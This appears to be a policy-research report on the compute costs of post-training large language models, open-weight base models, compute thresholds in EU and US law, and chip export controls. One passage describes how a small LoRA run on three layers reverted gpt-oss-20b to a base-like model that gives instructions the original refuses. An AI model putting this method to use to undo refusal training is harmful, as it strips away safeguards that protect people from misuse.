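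These difficulties may keep companies away from large-scale reinforcement learning. Another founder told Barber and Denain that companies behind the frontier are more interested in supervised fine-tuning, because it is easy to add examples to a fine-tuning dataset and hard to build a large reinforcement learning system. This is one supplier's impression, and Cursor, which began with reinforcement learning, is a counterexample.

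### What outsiders can copy or rent

Much of the technical knowledge is now public. Cursor built its training system on the open-source frameworks PyTorch and Ray, and used DeepSeek's open library DeepEP to send tokens between experts. Published papers had already described methods similar to the ones it uses for updating weights during a rollout and for reusing the choice of experts. Cursor has also released some of its low-level code for fast matrix multiplication on Nvidia chips. For training tasks, the company Prime Intellect runs a public hub of environments and an open library called verifiers.

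Developers can also pay others to run part of the system. Cursor hired Fireworks AI to generate Composer 2's rollouts, but built the trainer and the task environments itself. Fireworks also helped Harvey, a legal software company, train Kimi K3. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, a service that runs the distributed computation while the customer writes the training procedure and supplies the data. At launch, it offered LoRA, the method Harvey used, rather than the full-parameter training that Cursor did.

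A developer who rents such a service no longer needs specialists in parallel computing or hardware failures, at least for projects of moderate size. It still has to decide what the model should learn and how to recognise success. Harvey relied on legal experts for this, and Cursor ran a separate copy of its production system during training to make its simulated coding sessions realistic. A company without a product or users of its own would have to build or buy a substitute.

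Good tasks are in particular demand. Most cost between $200 and $2,000 each, according to Barber and Denain. The start-up Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on training with each one. The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because a task with a lower success rate may be impossible. Once the success rate reaches around 70%, a developer might replace the task with a harder one, so a growing training programme needs a continuous supply of new tasks.

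Writing these tasks depends more on knowledge of the field and long experience with leading models than on training in machine learning. One researcher suggested that a very heavy user of a coding agent may know the limits of current models better than an AI researcher does. Such experts are not especially hard to find, but it is harder to manage a growing number of them, check their work and make sure they don't simply have a language model do it. One founder said the company's earnings were limited only by the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality.

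## Does releasing a strong base model remove the main barrier?

Releasing a strong base model removes most of the cost of matching last year's best models. A developer who wants to match today's best will probably spend more on further training than it cost to train the base, so a free base saves a smaller share of the total. That developer still needs a base model, and a better one makes the further training more productive.

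### The argument and the people who make it

The case that a release removes the barrier goes like this:

1. Pretraining costs far more than any later stage.
2. Post-training is cheap, and developers have published its methods.
3. Whoever publishes a strong base model therefore gives others most of what they need to build a strong finished model.

Both supporters and opponents of open weights have used this argument. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) used it to argue that developers should keep some future models closed, at least at first. They estimated that Meta's Llama 2 70B cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, while anyone could run it on two rented GPUs for about $4 an hour. A graduate course in machine learning would teach someone enough to fine-tune it. They expected adapting an open model for a dangerous purpose to stay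 much cheaper than building one from scratch.

But they didn't think open weights would let outsiders catch up with the leaders. Advancing the frontier still took talent, data and compute that only large laboratories had, and fine-tuning mostly found new uses for abilities a model already had. They worried about misuse, which may require only one dangerous skill rather than a model as good as the best.

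The *Background* chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that customising a model takes much less knowledge, money and computing power than training one, and predicts that the gap will probably widen. It did widen for light customisation, but it reversed for the most ambitious projects, since Cursor used more than five times as much compute on Composer 2.5 as Moonshot had used on the base model. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government not to restrict the wide release of weights.

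The argument returned in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, whose weights it published ten days later. *Kimi K3开源在即，美国AI界陷入焦虑* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, argued that such a strong open model greatly reduces what later developers must spend to catch up, and so weakens closed companies' position.

Americans disagreed about open-weight models. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who called a world dominated by them "a dystopian hellscape". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought American companies would be wrong to give up on open weights. OpenAI and Google nevertheless signed a letter that Nvidia's Jensen Huang organised in support of open models. Anthropic refused to sign, according to Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026).

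### How the saving shrinks

The saving factor can be written as:

saving factor = 1 + (cost of the base ÷ cost of further training)

The table applies it to the projects whose costs are known or can be estimated. It covers final runs only.

| Model | Starting point | Saving factor | Cost of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 base | 20 | $0.3 million |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Olmo 3 32B base | 11 to 12.6 | $0.2 million |
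| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek's own base | under 11 | over $0.5 million |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 1.3 | $23–53 million (estimate) |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1.2 | $45–100 million (estimate) |

Olmo's factor is 11 for an outsider who gets only the base model and 12.6 for one who also gets the reasoning fine-tuning that the Think and Instruct models share. The factors for the two Composer models are less certain than the others.

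An open base model reduces a developer's total compute by a smaller factor when the developer aims for a more capable model, because the pretraining it replaces stays the same size while the rest of the work grows. R1's base took 19 times as many GPU-hours as its post-training, so starting from that base reduces the total by a factor of 20. If a developer did ten times as much post-training on the same base, the factor would be 2.9. With a hundred times as much, it would be 1.2, the same as for Composer 2.5. Experiments lower the factor further, as the Olmo 3 records show.

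An open base model can save a developer a lot of money even when the factor is low. On the assumptions behind the Composer estimates, K2.5 would have cost about $8 million to pretrain, compared with $5.6 million for V3's base. Cursor therefore saved more than someone repeating R1 would, even though its factor was far lower.

Cursor still needed a base model, because reinforcement learning would have had nothing to build on without one. Pretraining one like K2.5 would have added about 18% to the compute Cursor used for Composer 2.5. That figure doesn't include the time and staff a company needs to learn pretraining.

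### What remains to be paid

A developer can often match last year's best model without training anything, because someone has already published a finished model that is good enough. DeepSeek tested V4-Pro, its open model of April 2026, on 30 internal coding tasks. The Hugging Face article on *DeepSeek-V4* reports that it solved 67% of them, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from late 2025, which is a difference of one task. The developer still has to pay for hardware and for fitting the model to a particular job.

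The cost of pretraining a model as good as an existing one falls over time even if nobody releases a base model. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that an equally good model would have cost about $450,000 by September 2022. Better chips and algorithms would therefore have lowered this barrier anyway, and a release lowers it sooner.

Matching today's best model in one field costs much more. A developer who starts with an open base model still has to pay for further training, which probably cost Cursor several times as much as pretraining the base would have, and for the tasks, graders and expert knowledge that training requires.

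For a general model, the quality of the base becomes a problem again, because post-training improves some abilities much more than others. DeepSeek's two V4 models are a good example. Both had the same kind of post-training and about the same number of pretraining tokens, but V4-Pro has nearly six times as many parameters as V4-Flash. The scores come from DeepSeek's model card.

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
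|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA-Verified), base model | 30.1% | 55.2% |
| Obscure facts, finished model | 34.1% | 57.9% |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT), short answers | 40.8% | 31.7% |
| Competition mathematics, longest reasoning | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0), longest reasoning | 56.9% | 67.9% |

With long reasoning, the small model matched the large one in mathematics. It stayed far behind on a test of obscure facts, where post-training raised each model's score by only three or four points. Those gains are approximate because the base models answered with 25 worked examples in the prompt, while the finished models used their longest reasoning. The gap between the two models is much too large to be explained by this difference in testing. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6% on the same test. A developer who started from V4-Pro would probably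 need a better base model or a search tool to match that score.

*JFinBench* (2026) compares nine open models on Japanese financial certification exams. Scores tended to rise with total model size (a correlation of 0.82), and missing knowledge was the most common cause of error for most of the models. Post-training also helped. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot post-trained from K3, scored 3.5 points higher than K3 at the same size. Still, size is only a rough guide to how much a model knows, as one of DeepSeek's smaller models beat three models with about twice as many parameters.

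Kimi K3 came close to the best general models. In the comparison accompanying Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on 13 of the 33 tests of reasoning, coding and agent work given to both models. But Moonshot did its own pretraining. An outsider starting from K3 would begin near the July frontier and then have to improve the model in many fields at once while closed companies trained their next base models. No published project has matched the best general model this way.

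### Publishing the base, the finished model or both

An "open weights" release often includes only the finished model. When OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, both versions had already gone through reasoning training, and the company did not release their base models.

Within two weeks, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, had made the smaller version behave like a base model again. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025) describes the method. Clever prompts had not worked, but Morris reasoned that the pretrained knowledge was probably still in the weights and that a small change might bring back the old behaviour. He trained LoRA matrices on just three layers, about 60 million numbers or 0.3% of the model's size, using ordinary web documents as data. Training took four days on eight H200 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours,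 which costs about $1,500 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The new model continued ordinary text, stopped reasoning step by step and gave instructions that OpenAI's version refuses to give. It also reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried. It must have learned these passages before his training, which was very small. His model card for *gpt-oss-20b-base*, posted under the name jxm, lists 1,500 steps with 16 samples each, so the model saw at most 200 million tokens during that training.

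Morris didn't recover the original weights. He described the result as the base model's distribution "with some error", and the model still sometimes acted like an assistant when a prompt looked like a conversation. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how closely it matches the original base model, because they would need the original to compare. It is also unclear whether his version would respond to large-scale training as well as the original.

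DeepSeek, by contrast, published base and finished versions of both V4 models under the permissive MIT licence. Moonshot AI published a base checkpoint for K2 in its *Kimi-K2-Base* repository, but the K3 card lists a single finished model, which always reasons before it answers.

Withholding the base model does little to stop a developer who wants to build a specialist model. Harvey trained the finished K3, and the s1 team started from a finished Qwen model. A finished model may even offer more than a base model, since it contains the results of the original developer's post-training as well as its pretraining. It can also serve as a teacher for on-policy distillation. Other companies can benefit without using the weights. According to Huxiu, Thinking Machines Lab used open data from Kimi to post-train Inkling, an open model with about a trillion parameters.

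The lack of a base model matters more to a developer who wants to change the model deeply. Continued pretraining on raw text can erode what the model learned in post-training, which the developer then has to restore. Earlier reinforcement learning may also have narrowed the range of solutions the model tries, as it did in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, leaving less for new training to build on. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights from supervised fine-tuning onwards, and published it in that format. A developer who wants to update all the weights has to convert them to a more precise format first, but can't recover the precision lost to rounding.

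Researchers also lose a point of comparison when a developer withholds a base model. Moonshot had to compare K2's base with the older Qwen2.5-72B because Alibaba had not published the base of its larger Qwen3 model, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base*.

Withholding the base model is therefore a modest barrier. It adds work for a company planning a project on Cursor's scale, but that company can probably pay for it. Developers with smaller projects rarely need the base model.

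### What one more release adds

A new open base model matters to the extent that it is better than the models developers can already download. In 2026 they can download several strong ones, and if one of these is as good as the new release, the release saves them almost nothing. The saving factor doesn't measure this improvement, because it compares having a free base model with having none.

NTIA built this idea into its test of risk. Under that test, a restriction makes sense only if future open models would add substantially to the risks from models that are already public. Seger and colleagues took a similar idea from Shevlane and Dafoe, "counterfactual possession", meaning how likely people would be to get the same knowledge if nobody published it.

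Before K3, one of the strongest open models was Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Moonshot's comparison gives a rough measure of what K3 added:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.2 | 93.5 | 92.6 |
| Physics research problems (CritPt) | 20.9 | 23.4 | 28.6 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 82.7 | 88.3 | 88.0 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 46.2 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
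| Office automation (AutomationBench) | 12.9 | 30.8 | 29.1 |

K3 barely improved on GLM-5.2 in science questions, because GLM-5.2 was already near the top. In software engineering, K3 closed 21 of the 24 points between GLM-5.2 and Fable 5. Without K3, a company building a coding agent would have had to gain those 21 points through its own training. Small differences mean little here because the scores come from several sources and some of the models ran in different harnesses, but the 21-point gain is large.

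K3's lead over other open models may not have lasted long. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reported that MiniMax was developing a model with 2.7 trillion parameters for release as early as the third quarter of 2026. Alibaba had previewed Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights soon, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Parameter counts don't guarantee quality, but if either model was about as good as K3, K3 gave outsiders a head start of only some months.

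K2-Horizon, from November 2026, adds little to the abilities that outsiders can download. Its largest model led the open models in its developers' comparison on two benchmarks and came second on eight more, often behind GLM-5.2, which was already available. It reaches these scores with only 23 billion active parameters, though, which makes it cheaper to run. Its fuller documentation may be more valuable. As the Stanford computer scientist James Landay points out in Krywko's article, open weights alone can leave a model's data and development history unknown. Developers can build on such a model without learning how to make another.

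Judging releases one at a time can hide their combined effect. Each new model may be only slightly better than the last, but a series of them can greatly improve the best free model. DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion parameters at the end of 2024, and K3 had 2.8 trillion nineteen months later. NTIA also warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another one. It added that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they may find proof of a danger only after a model's release.

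### Ageing, hardware and licences

Several replies to the argument accept that a free base is valuable but deny that its release changes much in practice.

One reply is that base models become outdated. Less than four months after releasing Composer 2, Cursor had a model built on a new, larger base. A company that depends on other companies' base models needs a steady supply of them, and suppliers can stop releasing them. OpenAI and Google publish some models but keep their most capable ones closed, and Huxiu reported in July that China had begun to discuss limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. This is a good reply to the claim that one release lets outsiders keep up with the leaders, but it does little to answer Seger and colleagues' worry about misuse, since an old model remains as dangerous as it was when released.

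Another reply is that models of this size are too expensive for most people to use. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), about twelve times as much as Llama 2 70B's. They fit into the memory of one server with eight B300 GPUs, which would cost about $40 an hour at $5 per GPU per hour, or roughly $350,000 a year. That is ten times the hourly cost Seger and colleagues gave for Llama 2, but still tiny compared with the cost of training such a model. Developers without Nvidia hardware can run K3 on systems with Alibaba's and Huawei's chips, according to Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*.

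Serving many users is harder. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after announcing K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Chan sees this shortage as a reason to publish the model, since other companies then run it on their own machines. Seven providers soon offered K3, most at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) observes that K3, unlike R1, was not priced as a cheap substitute for closed models. A developer who adapts such a model may also have to make it faster. Cursor trained extra layers from scratch to predict several tokens ahead so that Composer 2 would run faster.

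Training a model takes more hardware than running it. A common method of updating all the weights uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weights, their gradients, a higher-precision copy of the weights and two running averages. For K3 that comes to about 45 terabytes, the memory of roughly 155 B300s, and the text being processed needs more. LoRA avoids most of this memory use, which is one reason it suits smaller companies. Model size therefore keeps individuals and small teams from fully retraining a model like K3, but it isn't much of an obstacle for a well-funded company. Moonshot reduced the obstacle further by publishing some of its infrastructure along with the weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists fast attention code, a library for communication between experts and tools for running agents at scale.

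Licences are the weakest of these barriers. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has total revenue above $20 million in twelve months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Established hosting companies will probably comply, because they are visible and have a business to protect. Seger and colleagues noted that violations are hard to detect once anyone can download a model, and that people who intend serious harm won't care about the terms.

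A national ban would have a similar limit. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*, a 2026 commentary on ChinaTechNews, argued that if the United States banned Chinese models, developers elsewhere would keep using them and American researchers would be at a disadvantage.

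## How do laws count compute that is added to an existing model?

The European Union, California and New York regulate the most advanced AI models by the compute used to train them, and all three count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. They differ on who is responsible when one company trains the base model and another trains it further. Under the EU's guidelines, the second company takes on a developer's duties if it adds more than a third of the original training compute. Under the two state laws, a company is responsible only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations itself, so a model's total compute can exceed that limit without any company being responsible for the model.

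### Why the thresholds suit pretraining

Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use compute because it combines a model's size and its amount of training data in one number, and because companies plan and allocate their compute before the large pretraining run begins. A developer should therefore estimate the total before that run and notify the Commission early if it expects to pass the threshold.

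Reinforcement learning is harder to plan this way, because its compute depends on how many rollouts the model generates and how long they become. Training may also have no clear end, as when Cursor updates Composer several times a day from users' reactions. If a second company does the later training, the two companies may not know the total compute, because the first can't predict how much others will add and the second may not know how much the base model took.

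The EU's AI Act adds up the compute used for pretraining, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work meant to improve a model before deployment. If the total for a general-purpose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider, the company legally responsible for the model, must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even if the provider publishes the weights, but it can try to convince the European Commission that the presumption is wrong.

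### The EU's one-third test

The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result. Under the Commission's general principle, the company becomes the provider when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes it as an indication of such a change if the later training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. At that threshold, the share by developer is 25% and the saving factor is 4.

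The new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider takes on the additional duties. A company that continues to train its own model doesn't create a new one, however much compute it adds.

A stricter test applies if the second company can't find out or estimate the original compute:

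- If the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Otherwise, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The Commission uses 10²³ as its rough minimum for a general-purpose model.

V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, so the ordinary limit for a company building on it is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If nobody could estimate V3's compute, the limit would be 33 times lower. R1's post-training took up to about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is well below the ordinary limit but more than five times the lower one.

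The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computing resources among the information a provider must keep for the authorities, but not among what it must give to companies building on its model. However, developers of open models often publish parameter and token counts, which are enough to estimate training compute.

Under the guidelines, the cumulative count includes the compute used to train any weights a developer reuses and to generate private training data, even data the developer throws away. It excludes failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a teacher model used for distillation. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

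The annex on counting compute doesn't mention rollouts. They resemble private synthetic data, so they probably belong in the cumulative count. But for models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". On a strict reading, that excludes generating rollouts, which is about a quarter of the arithmetic in reinforcement learning without a reference model. Whether a company close to the one-third limit exceeds it could therefore depend on how strictly the phrase is read.

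The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), but the rules for general-purpose models remain in place, according to the law firm DLA Piper. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

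Enforcement still depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter whose signatories want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about their compute.

### Three models under the test

The table applies the one-third test to three models. DeepSeek did all the training for the first two, so for them the third column assumes that a different company had started from V3.

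| Model and base | Later compute relative to base | Would the second company be the provider? | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 on V3 | 5.3% | No | about 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V3.2 on V3 | over 16% | Probably not | about 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5 | about 570% | Yes | 2.0–3.9 × 10²⁵ |

The 5.3% figure for R1 comes from DeepSeek's published GPU-hours, and the share of FLOP is probably lower. If R1-Zero counts as a teacher, its training is excluded and the figure falls to 1.7%. An outside company could have done more than six times as much training as DeepSeek did for R1 without becoming the provider. If such a company had made R1, the rules for general-purpose models would not have required anyone to document the training that turned V3 into a leading reasoning model.

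The Commission's one-third test has a serious weakness. The Commission expects a large amount of added compute to change a model significantly, but R1 changed significantly with very little. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still treat a company that makes such a change with less compute as the model's provider. Its FAQ makes that less likely because it describes the figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider.

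DeepSeek's figure of over 10% for V3.2's post-training is a minimum, and it measures cost, not FLOP. V3.2's continued pretraining adds 6.4% of V3's pretraining compute. An outside company would have passed the limit only if post-training had taken more than about 27% of that compute.

Composer 2.5 was trained further by a second company, Cursor. Cursor's training accounts for 85% of the total compute, which is 5.7 times the base model's compute and 17 times the limit. Cursor is therefore the provider under this test if it offers the model in the EU. The result would be the same even if Cursor's figure were badly wrong or generation didn't count.

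It is less certain whether Composer 2.5 exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, because the total relies on an outside estimate of K2.5's compute. K2.5, the base model, was probably below that threshold, at 3.0 to 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the compute used to train reused weights also counts, so Cursor's additions would push the total above the threshold. The total could be lower if Cursor measured its share of the compute in GPU-hours rather than FLOP. Using the lower estimate for K2.5, and assuming that Cursor's training ran at 10% utilisation and Moonshot's at 23% on similar chips, the total is almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP.

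In July 2025, the Commission thought that few modifications would meet the one-third test, which it called "primarily forward-looking". Composer 2 met the test eight months later, adding about three times the compute used to train its base model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, though National Law Review notes that some provisions start in 2027. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

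The definition of a frontier developer is narrower. It covers a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute on it. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 7 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.5 × 10²⁶ makes the result a frontier model, but on the plain reading neither company is a frontier developer. In the EU, the second company would be the provider of a model with systemic risk, because the compute it added equals 88% of the original.

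New York's RAISE Act now uses almost the same definitions. Governor Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that brought it closer to California's law, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "person" to include a group of people or companies "acting in concert", while California's act doesn't define "person". Under New York's definition, two companies that plan a model together might count as one developer, but a company that only downloads published weights probably isn't acting in concert with whoever released them.

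New York also dropped a rule on distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The version signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, as JD Supra describes. That rule would not have covered the cheapest projects, since copying a teacher model's reasoning can cost a few thousand dollars or less. It also applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute in aggregate. The old rule would have covered a $10 million model that such a company trained on a frontier model's outputs, but the amended law covers that model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

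| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Does later training count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When is a second company responsible? | It adds over a third of the original compute | It uses over 10²⁶ itself | It uses over 10²⁶ itself |
| Distillation | Teacher's training excluded, private data generation included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

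None of the three models in the previous table comes near 10²⁶. The model that Cursor and SpaceX planned with ten times the compute would exceed it, at roughly 2 to 4 × 10²⁶. SpaceX now owns Cursor, so responsibility is easier to assign than it would be between independent companies.

Before California passed SB 53, it considered SB 1047, which would also have covered models made by fine-tuning an already covered model with enough compute, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The fine-tuning threshold was eventually 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers.

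### Chip export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, mainly based on how fast the chips calculate. The first rules, in October 2022, also limited how fast chips could exchange data. Both limits make pretraining harder, because it needs thousands of fast chips working closely together. Much of the time in reinforcement learning is spent generating rollouts, which is similar to serving a model to users and can run on slower chips in several places.

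Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with later US rules. It has about 15% of the H800's peak arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. At the same utilisation, a pretraining run like V3's would take nearly seven times as many GPU-hours on H20s. Generation often depends more on memory speed, so an H20 can produce rollouts about as fast as an H800 when it isn't generating too many at once.

Cursor spread Composer 2's training run over three regions and had to send only small weight updates to the chips that generated outputs, which is evidence that the chips needn't be in one place. In the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's 32B Think model, generation took about 71% of the GPU-hours, and much of that work could in principle move to weaker or more distant chips. A Chinese company can also start from an open base model and avoid pretraining, the stage that export controls restrict most.

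But reinforcement learning at the frontier still takes a lot of compute. Composer 2.5 probably required 9 to 20 million GPU-hours on B300s, which are much faster than H20s, and xAI trained Grok 4 on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Weight updates still need fast arithmetic, and generation also needs well-connected chips when the model is very large. Kimi K3's weights alone, for example, would fill the memory of 17 H20s.

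Rollouts also use chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. Moonshot ran short of capacity for subscribers after announcing K3, so it presumably had little to spare for training. Controls that limit the total supply of chips therefore still restrict reinforcement learning, and do so much more than controls aimed only at large clusters or fast connections between chips.

China has proposed its own export controls, which could affect the supply of open base models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 AI technologies, published on October 16, that includes some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports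 that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

Foreign developers could therefore keep building on K2.5 and K3, whose weights are already public. A stronger successor wouldn't have that exemption before its release, so if the list covered it, its developer would need a licence to publish it abroad.
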